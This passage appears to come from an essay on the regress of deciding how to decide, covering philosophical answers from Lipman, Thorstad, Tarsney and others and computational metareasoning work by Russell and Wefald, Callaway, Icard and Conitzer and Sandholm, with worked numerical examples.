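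The theorem lets an agent answer one demand for further justification. If a friend asks whether he should have considered thinking for longer, he can say that his ranking already included that option. So he doesn't need an endless series of further evaluations to justify following his own. That may be all the justification he needs if rationality requires only coherence, but a fixed point doesn't make the beliefs of the man who misread the article reasonable.

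### An agent unsure which rule is correct

Lipman's agent is uncertain about his options but has some way of ranking them. The ticket holder who couldn't decide between expected utility and a risk-weighted rule has no way of ranking hers. The regress of rules she faces also has a fixed point under certain conditions.

A bet on a fair coin pays £192 or nothing. Under one rule, the bet is worth its expected payoff, £96. Under a cautious rule, it is worth the average of its expected payoff and its worst possible payoff, which is £48. The agent thinks each rule has a 50% chance of being correct, so she thinks the bet is equally likely to be worth £96 or £48.

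This is another gamble, and she can apply both rules to it. The first rule gives £72. The cautious rule averages £72 with the worst value, £48, which gives £60. If she is still equally unsure which rule to use at this level, she can apply both again.

| Level | Expected-value rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 48 |
| 2 | 72 | 60 |
| 3 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 | 64.50 | 63.75 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter at each level, and both values approach £64. She never becomes more confident in either rule, but the difference between them matters less at each level. If someone offers her £62 instead of the bet, both rules rank the bet higher from level 3 on. If the offer is £64, the rules rank the two options differently at every finite level, although in the limit the bet and the offer are equally good.

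The same thing happens for any finite set of options if the agent's rules meet several conditions. There must be finitely many rules, and each must give every option a value on a common scale, whatever the uncertainty about that option. Each rule must also be continuous, so that small changes in the values it starts from make only small changes in the values it gives. And the same rules must apply at every level with the same probabilities. This last condition reflects the idea that the right response to uncertainty shouldn't depend on whether the agent is unsure about the facts or about the rules.

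The most important condition is a dominance principle. If none of the amounts an option might be worth is less than x, and at least one is more than x, then the option must be worth more than x. The same holds with "less" and "more" swapped. Every rule must therefore give a value strictly between the lowest and highest values it starts from.

So the lowest value rises at each level and the highest falls, unless they have already met. Suppose they approached two different limits, say £60 and £70. Every rule would give more than £60, by some margin, when applied to values ranging from £60 to £70. By continuity, the rules would also give more than £60 at a level where the lowest and highest values were close enough to those limits. But the lowest value can't rise above £60 if that is its limit, so the two limits must be the same.

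### When the verdicts fail to converge

Some serious decision rules violate the dominance principle. The worst-case rule values an option at the lowest amount it might be worth, so its valuation never moves towards those of the other rules. Suppose a bet pays £100 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, and the agent is 99% confident in expected value and 1% confident in the worst-case rule. At level 1 the bet is worth £99 under expected value and nothing under the worst-case rule. At level 2 it is worth 0.99 × £99 = £98.01 under expected value, and this falls by 1% with each further level, while the worst-case value stays at zero. From level 917 on, the bet is worth less than a penny under both rules, so the agent chooses a guaranteed penny over the bet because of a rule in which she has only 1% confidence.

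If she also gives some credence to a best-case rule, which values options at the highest amount they might be worth, the verdicts don't converge at all, because that rule keeps the top of the range fixed while the other rule keeps the bottom fixed.

So the agent can be unsure about almost everything except dominance. Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that any escape from this regress needs at least one norm that binds an agent whatever she believes about it. In practice, dominance would have to be that norm here, because otherwise a small doubt about dominance could undo the result.

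Convergence can also fail if the rules change from level to level. The range might shrink from 0–100 to 15–85, then to 22.5–77.5, and so on, approaching 30–70 but never getting narrower than that. The agent could then ask how to value an option that might be worth anything from 30 to 70, and a rule for answering this would belong to level ω.

If she has finitely many complete rules at every ordinal level, and they all respect dominance, the range eventually closes, even if the rules are discontinuous and differ between levels. Each time the lowest value rises, it passes a fraction it will never pass again. There are only countably many fractions but uncountably many levels below ω₁, so the lowest value must stop rising before ω₁.

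The common scale matters too. William MacAskill describes a case with two options, A and B. A is worth 0 with probability 18/23 and 4 with probability 5/23, and in the same two states B is worth 1 and 0. The agent is 18/23 confident in expected value and 5/23 confident in a rule that averages the square roots of each option's advantage over the worst option in each state:

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B |
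|---|---|---|
| Expected value (18/23) | 20/23 | 18/23 |
| Square roots (5/23) | 10/23 | 18/23 |

Suppose only differences between options matter. She can then subtract 18/23 from both values in the first row and 10/23 from both in the second. If she multiplies everything by 23/2, A is worth 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, while B is worth 0 under the first and 4 under the second. The options have exchanged places, and they will do so again at each level.

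A common scale rules this out, because she can't subtract different amounts in different rows. It also rules out the square-root rule. If she multiplied all the original payoffs by 4, the expected values would quadruple but the square-root values would only double, so the comparison between the two rules would depend on her choice of units.

### Agents who can't climb that far

Nobody has opinions about the right decision rule at very high finite levels, let alone at ω₁. Thorstad notes that the regress of decision costs is a problem for bounded agents, so an answer that only an unlimited agent could use doesn't seem to solve it. Lin notes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life we stop at some finite level, and takes the problem to be explaining why it is rational to stop there. The existence of a limit that nobody reaches doesn't obviously explain this.

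But an agent doesn't have to climb to a limit in order to use it. In the coin example, one third of the expected-value figure plus two thirds of the cautious figure comes to £64 at every level. The agent can therefore find the limit from the first row:

1/3 × 96 + 2/3 × 48 = 64

Often she doesn't need the limit. If someone offers her £50 instead of the bet, she can stop at level 2, where the values are £72 and £60. Every later value must lie between those two, so further thought about the rules would not make her prefer the £50. This gives her a good reason to stop at a finite level, at least if she knows that the conditions for convergence hold.

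The reply works less well when thinking takes effort. If the alternative is £62, choosing correctly gains her only £2, and like the agent who ranked the two tests, she may put in effort worth more than that before she finds this out. A modeller could include this effort in Lipman's set of options and say which option seems best to her, but she would still have to decide whether to start calculating.

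## Answers that stop at a finite level

People stop deliberating at some finite level and act, without having worked out that it was the right place to stop. Several philosophers and economists have tried to explain how this can be rational.

Looking for the best place to stop would restart the regress, because that search takes effort too. According to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), the higher-level problem is also usually harder than the one below it.

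### Settling for good enough

One response is to stop looking for the best option. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that meets it. The traveller who booked the first room under $150 with breakfast and three stars was a satisficer. Thorstad points out that her method treats a $149 room and a $1 room alike, gives no weight to a rewards programme, and rejects a room without breakfast even if the saving would buy the best breakfast in town.

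The philosopher Jon Elster applied satisficing to the regress in 1983. As Thorstad reports his view, an agent should at some level decide to stop deliberating and satisfice, and this is fully rational. The regress seems to depend on the demand for the best, because there might always be a better way of choosing. Someone choosing from a shelf of artisanal vinegars can easily find an affordable bottle with the right flavour, but she might need half an hour to find the best one.

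*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the regress "Hamlet's problem" and makes a similar proposal. It allows reasoning about reasoning without requiring it, and accepts that the choice at the highest level may not be optimal, since "at some level, one has to take one's chances".

Thorstad objects that a satisficer has to get her aspiration level from somewhere. She also needs an order in which to look at the options and a way of adjusting her aspirations as she learns, and people often choose all of these by deliberating. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose each bottle of vinegar is worth between 0 and 100 to the shopper, with every value equally likely, and inspecting a bottle costs her 2. If she takes the first bottle worth at least a, it will be worth (a + 100)/2 on average, and she will inspect 100/(100 − a) bottles on average before she finds it. Her expected gain is therefore

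(a + 100)/2 − 200/(100 − a)

| Aspiration level | Average value of the bottle | Average cost of looking | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 50 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 97 | 98.5 | 66.7 | 31.8 |

The best aspiration level is 80, and setting it at 97 is worse than taking the first bottle. But she has to solve a maximisation problem to learn this. If she would otherwise have guessed 50, solving the problem gains her 9, and she can ask whether the effort would outweigh that gain.

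A satisficer might reply that her guess of 50 was good enough, and that she never had to deliberate about it. But the shopper who picked 97 without thinking was also satisficing. Thorstad agrees that we must make decisions at some level without deliberating about them at a higher one, but he says that a solution has to argue for this, and that acting without deliberation doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result.

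The reply is stronger if "good enough" describes what rationality requires, and not just a method of search. Then the shopper with an aspiration level of 50 needn't show that stopping was best. Michael Slote defends such a standard. He imagines someone selling her house for a price she finds satisfactory when she could get more with no added delay or risk, and holds that she may rationally turn the extra money down. Thorstad can't see how this could be rational, since she could at least give the money to charity. He suspects that the case seems plausible only because we find it hard to imagine a higher price with no drawbacks.

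Elster's answer faces a dilemma. If satisficing is only a method, a maximiser can recommend it whenever it does better than the alternatives after accounting for effort, and we still need to explain why the agent may adopt it without checking that it does. If satisficing is the standard of rational choice, the regress ends, but the agent may also pass up a better option that takes no extra effort.

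### Acts that come from appropriate deliberation

Simon held that behaviour is rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so the traveller doesn't have to defend choosing a poor room if she can defend how she chose it. Frank Knight had described this kind of case as a paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Simon's view removes the paradox because it makes the resulting act rational.

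Thorstad calls this the way of indirection, and notes that some theorists extend it to higher levels. If a complete set of options like Lipman's contains a best one, every choice that follows from it counts as rational too. If the best option is to satisfice, it is rational to book whatever room results and irrational to think further.

Without such a set, the formula doesn't explain what "appropriate" means. If deliberation were appropriate only when earlier appropriate deliberation had produced it, Ryle's regress would return. If deliberation is appropriate because it usually works well for the time and effort it takes, that fact about the method is what stops the regress.

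Thorstad's main objection is that the way of indirection forces us to give the same verdict on an act, on the reasoning behind it and on the choice of that reasoning. He tests this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many intelligent people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents, because if the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10. Thorstad adopts the explanation that people replace "$1.00 more than" with "$1.00" and reason quickly from there.

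People who get the puzzle wrong may still have chosen their method well. They seem to notice the risk of error, though psychologists first thought they didn't. Later experiments found that people take longer over the puzzle, and feel less sure that they are right, than with versions that have no tempting wrong answer. Letting the quick answer stand doesn't show that they control their thinking badly either. Checking every quick answer would waste a lot of effort on correct ones, so a good policy for checking has to let some mistakes through. People tend not to make the faulty substitution when experimenters change the numbers in the puzzle, which suggests that their policy lets few mistakes through.

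Suppose that quick answers which feel like this one are wrong one time in fifty, that a mistake lowers the person's payoff by 20, and that checking lowers it by 1. Checking then prevents an average loss of only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so it isn't worth doing. Someone offers her a small bet on the price of the ball, and she bets on ten cents. Thorstad says she controlled her thinking rationally but reasoned and acted irrationally. Under Simon's formula, the bet is rational if her reasoning counts as appropriate. The extended version implies that both her reasoning and the bet are rational.

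A defender of Simon could call the bet unlucky instead of irrational, like leaving an umbrella at home because of a wrong forecast. The comparison is weak, because the person who left the umbrella lacked information, while the puzzle states everything needed to solve it. People who learn of such an error also tend to withdraw their answer. They might say they had reasoned sensibly, but, as Thorstad observes, they don't insist that the answer therefore needs no correction.

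The example is less clear for an evaluation-following agent. If she is 98% confident that the ball costs ten cents, betting on ten cents ranks first in her evaluation. Her bet is irrational only by a standard that requires her probabilities to respect arithmetic, and Hacking relaxed that requirement so that someone could be unsure about a digit of π. A rational choice of method can produce an action that is wrong given what the agent knew. Whether the action is also irrational depends on whether we judge it by the probabilities she had or by those her information supports.

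### Judging each level on its own

Thorstad's alternative, level separation, applies the same maximising standard directly at each level. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and the same test applies to methods of choosing. The two verdicts can differ because the effort of deciding affects the value of a method but not the value of a room.

This answer is meant to stop the regress by denying that the agent has one endless problem to solve. She faces a decision at a given level only if she has options there that she can take as a rational agent, and for most people this probably means only the first few levels. Even if she could deliberate at the twelfth level, doing nothing there might well be best. Each problem makes sense by itself, so there is no need for a solution that fits them all together, which Lipman's theorem and the argument about Mongin's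 firm were meant to provide. People don't need elaborate beliefs about their own thinking either. On a view of metacognition that Thorstad describes as increasingly popular, they control their thinking largely by attending to feelings that arise as they deliberate, such as a sense that an answer isn't right.

In the case of the two tests, tossing a coin is worth 6.5 and ranking the tests first is worth 6, so tossing the coin is the rational method. Suppose the coin picks Test X. Test Y has a higher net gain, so running X is the wrong act at the level of tests, even though the agent chose it by the rational method. To be sure of running Y, she would have had to use a worse method.

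This may look like conflicting advice. Thorstad can reply that he is giving standards of correctness, which determine whether a choice was rational, not a procedure for making it. He accepts that working out expected utilities is often a poor way to maximise them. The agent can toss her coin and admit that some of the resulting choices will fall short. But this reply makes level separation less helpful to someone who is still deciding. It implies that there is a correct amount of thinking for her to do, and she may have no way to find out what it is.

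Thorstad also supports separate verdicts with the case of a mother who is busy working out how to pay for food, educate her children and keep the lights on. She gives little thought to a loan, borrows too much, and her family loses its home. Thorstad thinks she divided her attention rationally but took the loan irrationally, because her family can blame her for taking it and couldn't if that had been rational. This last claim is doubtful, since people often blame each other for selfish acts that were rational. Blame shows that an act was irrational only if we assume, as he does for simplicity, that acting rightly and acting rationally are the same.

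### What could make it rational to stop

*Deciding How to Decide* (Smith 1991) asks in its subtitle whether there is a regress problem at all, and Thorstad cites it and Lin's paper on what the problem could be. There is room to doubt that there is one. Ruth can always ask whether she chose her first step sensibly, but it doesn't follow that the step was unjustified until she asked. People are often justified in things they have never tried to justify. The regress is a problem only if something is wrong with leaving the next question unasked.

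Lin asks what makes it rational to stop where we do, and Tarsney classifies his answer as a form of externalism based on adaptive rationality. Externalism about norms is the view that some norm binds an agent whatever she believes about it. On the adaptive view, a simple rule is rational to use if it performs well in the environment where the agent uses it. On such an account, stopping can be rational because the habit of stopping there works well. The agent doesn't have to establish that it works well, so she doesn't need a further decision to justify stopping.

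The agent who tosses a coin between tests shows how this might go. Suppose that the net gains of the tests she meets differ either by 3 or by 13, and let q be the proportion of pairs that differ by 13. Ranking a pair gains her half the difference, so its average gain is

1.5(1 − q) + 6.5q = 1.5 + 5q

and this exceeds the cost of 2 only if q is more than 0.1. In a laboratory where one pair in twenty differs by 13, tossing a coin without further thought is the better habit. In a laboratory where one pair in four does, she should rank them.

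The weak point is that two agents with the same beliefs and the same habit could work in these two laboratories, and it seems odd to call one rational and the other irrational if neither has any idea what q is. An externalist can reply that we already accept something similar about perception, since a child with good eyesight can know there is a dog in the garden without knowing anything about how reliable eyes are. He can add that the second agent will probably notice, after a few dozen tests, that the coin is losing her money, which would give her a reason to change her habit. But that doesn't help her on the first day, when she learns nothing about which laboratory she is in by following her own evaluation.

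### When there is no time to consult the theory

Icard reaches a related result by asking what decision theory is for. The example of the driver racing towards a fork showed that we can't always decide what to do by consulting the theory, because consulting it means deliberating, and the theory sometimes implies that we shouldn't deliberate.

The ways of avoiding this conclusion look worse. If the theory never recommended against deliberating, thinking would always be worth the time and effort, and the two tests show that it isn't. If consulting the theory weren't deliberation, someone could do it without spending any time or effort. Hacking came close to assuming this when he ignored the ten minutes his scientist spent with a pencil, but the driver doesn't have ten minutes.

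Icard's distinction between design, assessment and deliberation explains how the theory can still be relevant to a driver who can't use it at the fork. A passenger can work out afterwards that swerving left at once was the best thing to do, which is assessment. A driving instructor can do the calculation in advance and drill the habit into his pupils, which is design. The driver can use the theory to deliberate on another occasion, perhaps when planning his route the night before. He can't deliberate with it at the fork because deliberation, unlike the other two uses, requires him to consult the theory himself.

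Design can also be worthwhile when thinking about each case isn't. An agent who always ranks her two tests loses 0.5 each time compared with tossing a coin, but working this out for a single pair isn't worth the effort. If working it out takes 50 units of effort, an agent who does so once and then stops ranking recovers that effort after 100 pairs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* discusses bounded optimality, a formal version of this idea from computer science.

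The designer still had to decide to spend the 50, and might have spent it badly. So the regress remains, but design moves the decision to someone with more time, or to a calmer moment in the same person's life.

The point applies to single steps of thought as well as to whole methods. Icard quotes Alan Turing, who observed in 1950 that a reasoner can draw a very large number of permissible inferences at each stage, and that choosing well among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". Turing thought a machine might get some of its rules for choosing from an authority and work out others for itself. Icard proposes treating an inference as a means to whatever end the agent is pursuing. In an example he takes from the logician Johan van Benthem, a waiter brings three dishes to a table, asks who ordered the first two, and infers who ordered the third. The waiter could have inferred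 many other things, but this inference was a good one because it told him where to put the last plate, and he didn't have to consult a theory of inference first.

### A norm that applies whatever the agent believes

Faster reasoning would help the driver, but not the ticket holder who can't decide how much weight to give to risk. Tarsney's argument is about an agent with no computational limits. She reasons instantly, without using up any resources, and is certain of every logical truth, but she can still be unsure which norms are correct.

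Tarsney calls a norm internal if it applies to an agent only when she has enough confidence in it or in what it recommends, and external if it applies however little she believes it. If every norm is internal, an agent who gives some credence to a rival norm that forbids an act can't rationally do it unless she accepts a higher norm for dealing with this doubt. But she ought to have some doubt at every level, because there is far less to go on in assessing norms than in physics, so nothing she does would then ever be rationally permitted. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that at least one norm is external.

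An internalist could deny that her doubts leave her stuck. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, proposes that the regress can end in convergence, as with the two rules that both approached £64. Tarsney objects that the conditions for convergence rule out some popular norms, including the rule of following the theory one finds most probable. An internalist might also say that an agent can act on a norm once her doubts about it are small enough. Tarsney finds this reply unpromising but doesn't examine it.

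Tarsney's second argument doesn't involve a regress. The correct theory of rationality applies to everyone, including people who reject it. Otherwise nobody could have false beliefs about what is rational. Suppose that a requirement applied only to people who were at least 50% confident that it did. Someone who was 47% confident that she was required to see a doctor could then infer with certainty that she wasn't, which can't be good reasoning.

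Tarsney chooses the enkratic principle as the one external norm. It requires an agent to act on her beliefs about what she has reason to do. If she is certain that one option has the most reason in its favour, she must take it. If she is uncertain, she must consider both how likely the reasons are and how strong they would be. In Tarsney's working version of the principle, she should maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the objective reasons for it. Suppose she is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better for her, which she values at 1, and 10% confident that it is a serious wrong, which she values at −100. The expected choiceworthiness of eating meat is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so she should not eat it, even though she thinks it is probably permissible.

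Some philosophers stop the regress lower down, by saying that the true moral theory binds people whatever they believe about it. Tarsney thinks a case from Abelard Podgorski nearly refutes this. An agent gives two moral theories equal credence. A safe option is worth 0 according to both, and a risky option has two equally likely outcomes:

| Outcome of the risky option | Worth according to theory 1 | Worth according to theory 2 |
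|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 1 | −2 |
| Second outcome | −2 | 1 |

Both theories give the risky option an expected value of −0.5, so both recommend the safe option. But suppose the agent knows that the first outcome will occur if and only if theory 1 is true. Then the risky option is certain to be worth 1. If the true theory alone determined what she should do, she would have to take the safe option even though she correctly knew it was worse. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this because it takes into account her uncertainty about both the theories and the outcome.

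The principle is insensitive by design to her doubts about rationality. If the choiceworthiness of the ticket holder's options is proportional to the money they pay, the gamble has an expected choiceworthiness of 1,090 and the sure payment 1,000, so she should take the gamble. Her 60% confidence in the risk-weighted rule makes no difference, because it is a belief about how to respond to reasons, not about what reasons there are. Tarsney says he uses this version of the principle mainly because it is familiar. He leans towards a weaker one, which also doesn't require her to appeal to a higher norm. It forbids an option only if another is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. By that test she may choose either, since the sure payment is more likely to give her at least $1,000 and the gamble is more likely to give her $2,000.

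### Whether such a norm can guide anyone

Internalists complain that a norm is no use to someone who doubts it. In *Should You Look Before You Leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Andrew Sepielli describes what he calls the Guidance Regress Problem. He wanted morality to guide action, and had assumed that it could do so only by telling him what to do when he was uncertain. But there seems to be no limit to the levels at which he might be uncertain. On this view, telling the ticket holder that she must maximise expected choiceworthiness doesn't help, because she isn't sure that she should maximise anything. She is much like the person in the maze who is told that the best plan is to walk straight to the exit.

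Sepielli responds by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord on one without hesitating. On a banjo, he feels lost and has to try. Someone whose doubts about a norm are like his doubts about the guitar can act on it without feeling that she is taking a leap in the dark. According to Tarsney, Sepielli admits that this explains how people manage to act, but not why acting isn't reckless. Sepielli concludes that people still have to leap, but that it is better to do so at a higher level than at a lower one. Tarsney finds this plausible for people like us, but much less so for an agent with unlimited reasoning ability.

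Brian Weatherson, whom Tarsney quotes, replies that every theory imposes a standard that somebody could sincerely reject, including the theory that norms bind only those who accept them. If he is right, internalists can't meet their own demand, but that doesn't show that external norms provide guidance.

A more direct reply is that an agent can follow the enkratic principle without believing it. If Ruth thinks she has most reason to have the scan, and has it for that reason, she does what the principle requires even if she has never heard of it. Her beliefs about the scan guide her, and the principle explains why it is rational to let them. This works as long as she has beliefs about her reasons and can combine them into a ranking. But the ticket holder doesn't know how to combine hers. The principle determines which choice would be rational for her, so we can use it to assess her choice,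 but it may not help her make it.

Tarsney's answer also doesn't remove the problem that thinking takes time and effort. He argues that if an external norm binds agents who can think without using either, an external norm binds the rest of us too, because what rationality requires shouldn't change abruptly as thinking takes less time and effort. But someone who ought to maximise expected choiceworthiness must still decide how long to spend estimating it.

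### Which answers add a ground

Suppose Ruth books the scan without comparing it with phoning the specialist, and her friend asks what entitled her to skip the comparison.

Thorstad and Icard deny that meta-level choices need a separate ground, so they can answer without introducing a new kind of reason. Skipping the comparison was rational if making it would have taken more effort than it was likely to be worth, and what counts as worth the effort depends on the same concerns about pain and recovery that determine how the drugs rank against the operation. They also have to accept that she may not have known that skipping the comparison was rational.

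Treating "good enough" as the standard of rationality adds a ground for stopping, because Ruth could then be justified in skipping a comparison she knew was worth making. Simon adds a different ground by making the rationality of the booking depend on how she arrived at it. On an adaptive account like Lin's, she was entitled to stop because her habit of stopping works well in circumstances like hers. This ground lies outside her beliefs and values, and she could follow her evaluation perfectly and still lack it.

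Tarsney also adds a ground, but it isn't specific to choosing what to investigate, because the enkratic principle applies to the scan and the operation in the same way. If Ruth's evaluation ranks her options by expected choiceworthiness, she already satisfies the principle by following the evaluation. The principle adds an explanation of why following the evaluation is rational, even if she is unsure whether it is.

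## How computational agents choose what to compute

Ruth could skip a comparison without being able to say why that was sensible. But a program compares two options only if somebody wrote or trained it to do so, and its builder has to give it some way of determining which calculations to run and when to stop. Computer scientists have designed rules for this since the 1980s.

### The value of a computation

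Hacking treated a calculation as a kind of experiment, but he considered one calculation at a time. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald dealt with calculations that lead to others. According to *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. An agent that controlled its thinking perfectly would keep performing the computation with the highest value until none had a positive value, and then act.

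Callaway and colleagues describe the whole problem as a meta-level Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each action moves an agent from one state of the world to another, with certain probabilities, and brings a reward. At the meta-level, the states are the agent's own beliefs:

- A belief state b gives probabilities to the possibilities that bear on the decision.
- The actions are computations, plus the action of stopping.
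- A computation c moves the agent from b to a new belief state, with probabilities that depend on b, and has a reward of −cost(c).
- Stopping has a reward of max_a E[u(a) | b], the expected utility of the best act by the agent's current beliefs.

In the main example, a tornado is approaching and an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate. She can run slow computer simulations, each of which gives a rough estimate of the damage to one city. Her belief state is the probability she assigns to serious damage in each city, each computation is one simulation, and stopping means giving the evacuation orders.

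The reward for stopping is the value the manager expects from her orders, which matches their actual value on average only if her model of the tornado is unbiased. With a bad model, she could choose her simulations perfectly by this standard and still evacuate the wrong cities.

### Looking one step ahead

Working out the best policy for such a process usually takes far too long. Russell and Wefald therefore used a shortcut, which values each computation as if it were the last one before acting:

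VOC₁(c) = expected value of acting after c − value of acting now − cost(c)

This can go badly wrong. Suppose a safe option pays 50, and a risky one pays 100 if two independent facts both hold and otherwise nothing. The agent could work out either fact from what it already knows, and gives each a probability of 0.4. The risky option is then worth 0.16 × 100 = 16. If the agent checks one fact and it holds, the risky option rises to 40, which is still less than 50. So no result of a single check would change what the agent does, and either check alone is worth nothing. But if it checks both, it can take the risky option exactly when that option pays:

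0.16 × 100 + 0.84 × 50 = 58

Checking both facts is therefore worth 8 before costs. If each check costs 2, the full process looks like this:

| What the agent has found | Value of acting now | Value of checking another fact and continuing in the best way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 55.2 |
| One fact holds | 50 | 68 |
| One fact fails | 50 | 48 |

The agent should check one fact, and check the other only if the first holds. It will make 1.4 checks on average, which lowers its expected gain by 2.8, from 8 to 5.2. Under the one-step rule, the first check has a value of −2, so the agent takes the safe 50 at once.

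An agent that judges each computation separately can make the same mistake as the agent who priced each digit of a safe's code separately. Callaway and colleagues point out that this one-step rule is optimal when computation has diminishing returns, so that each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Otherwise, an agent following the rule thinks too little. For example, one simulation may be too unreliable to rule out an evacuation when two would be enough, so the agent runs neither.

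The same thing happens in one of the simplest tasks they tested. An agent predicts whether a price will go up or down, scoring 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each step of thought produces one piece of evidence for "up" or "down" and subtracts a fixed penalty from the score. Suppose the agent starts by treating every possible chance of a rise as equally likely. After one piece of evidence, it is 2/3 confident in a prediction, which is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A second piece can only support this prediction or leave the agent undecided, so it has no value under the one-step rule, and the agent stops however small the penalty is. Yet if the second piece disagreed with the first, a third could break the tie. With that possibility included, continuing adds at least 0.067 to the expected score before penalties, and is worthwhile whenever the penalty per step is less than 0.05.

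To remedy this, Callaway and colleagues had a program learn how far ahead to look. If more computing never makes the decision worse on average, the benefit of starting to compute lies between the benefit of one computation and the benefit of learning everything relevant. In the example with two facts, these limits are 0 and 8. The program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of such limits, minus a multiple of the cost, and finds good weights by trial and error. For the prediction task, it tried 500 sets of weights, each on 2,500 simulated decisions.

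In new tests, the learned policy earned at most 5.19% less than the best possible policy. It beat the one-step rule by 20.3% on average at step penalties where the best policy took more than one step. In a similar formula fitted to the exact values, the benefit of complete information had the larger weight when the penalty per step was 0.001. When the penalty was 0.1, the one-step figure was enough by itself, because taking more than one step was not worthwhile.

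### Paying for the choice

A learned or calculated rule also takes some effort to apply, and a fair test has to include that effort. Icard ran such a test with eight simulated agents, each facing decisions that depended on up to five uncertain variables, with utilities from 0 to 100. An agent could think only by drawing random samples from its model of the variables, much as a person might imagine a few possible outcomes. It then chose the act that did best across its samples. Each sample carried a penalty, which varied between decisions and averaged 1.5.

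Seven of the agents always drew the same number of samples. The eighth first looked at the cost of a sample and applied a crude rule: draw 1 sample if the cost is above 2.5, 2 if it is between 1.5 and 2.5, 4 if it is between 1 and 1.5, 9 if it is between 0.5 and 1, and 15 if it is lower still. Icard charged this agent for applying the rule, at the price of one extra sample. Over 100,000 runs, the average results after all costs were:

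| Samples drawn | Average utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 67.4 |
| 3 | 67.4 |
| 4 | 66.8 |
| 5 | 65.9 |
| 7 | 63.5 |
| 9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by the rule | 68.5 |

The eighth agent earned 70.6 when the rule was free, so it would still have come out ahead if each use had cost 3, twice the average price of a sample.

So choosing how much to think can be worth the effort, even though the agent never works out whether it is. The rule gained 1.1 over the best fixed number of samples, while drawing two samples instead of nine gained 6.3. Most of the improvement was therefore available to an agent that always drew the same number of samples, as long as somebody had chosen that number well. The rule also depended on outside help, because Icard chose its thresholds beforehand and the agent's results don't account for the effort this took him.

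### How hard the best choice is

Icard's rule was crude, and mathematical results suggest that good rules will often have to be. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three basic versions of the problem of choosing what to compute are computationally hard.

One version of the problem is how to divide computing time among several tasks. In one example, a newspaper company has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save by spending a given time on each. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend the whole night on the third city, which saves 4. The company therefore can't find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the best five-hour plan.

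Conitzer and Sandholm show that this problem is NP-complete. Roughly, a fast method for solving every case would also yield fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones, such as choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack. The problem becomes easy if every task has diminishing returns, the same condition that makes the one-step rule optimal. But they note that real algorithms often have a setup phase with no improvement, or make new progress after switching methods.

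Another version concerns which options to examine before choosing one. A robot can dig for gold at site A, silver at B or copper at C, or not dig:

| Option | Probability of success | Utility if successful | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at A | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver at B | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper at C | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| No digging | certain | 1 | none |

Digging and finding nothing is worth 0. The tests at B and C are perfect, and the test at A is right 14 times out of 15. Without any tests, the robot should dig at B, which is worth 1.5. With 5 units of time, it should test B first. If there is silver, it should test A, because only gold could change where it digs. If there isn't, it should test C. This plan is worth about 2.28. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best first test is NP-hard in general, even when each option allows at most one test and has only two possible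 results. They use physical tests to explain the problem, but the proof also applies to steps of deliberation.

In the last version, the agent chooses a limited number of tests to find out which state the world is in. This problem is NP-hard under a natural restriction. Without the restriction it is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard and probably harder.

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case. An agent therefore can't count on finding the best plan for its thinking before it starts, but an approximate plan may still be good enough, as it was for Icard's eighth agent.

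Pedro Ortega and his co-authors raise a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Suppose that maximising the utility U(π) of a policy π is too hard. An agent that uses meta-reasoning maximises U(π) − C(π) instead, where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But if we call this difference U′(π), maximising it is a problem of the same form as the original. Solving it also takes resources, so the same reasoning leads to U″, and so on. They conclude that an agent can never take full account of its own resources for deliberation.

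One proposal models deliberation as a process that gets interrupted. The agent tries only to maximise its utility, U, and always has its best answer so far ready. At some moment it can't predict, its resources run out and it has to use that answer. An observer might describe the result as a compromise between utility and effort, but the agent never calculated one. In one version, the agent draws options at random according to its prior beliefs about which are good, and accepts or rejects each using a test that favours high utility. A single parameter, α, determines how demanding the test is.

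This describes an agent well if the agent has no control over its time. It helps less if the agent or its designer can choose α, because choosing how demanding to be brings back the old question of how long to think. The objection succeeds against using meta-reasoning to define perfect choice for a limited agent, but it doesn't affect Icard's result, because his eighth agent did better than the others without optimising its own thinking. Ortega and his co-authors accept that agents can use meta-reasoning in this way.

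### Ways to stop the regress in a machine

The most direct way to stop the regress is to make the top level take so little time that it hardly matters, and to treat that time as fixed. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide an agent's time into three parts: t_e for solving the problem, t_m for planning how to solve it, and t_mm for deciding how much time to give to each. They treat t_mm as a constant.

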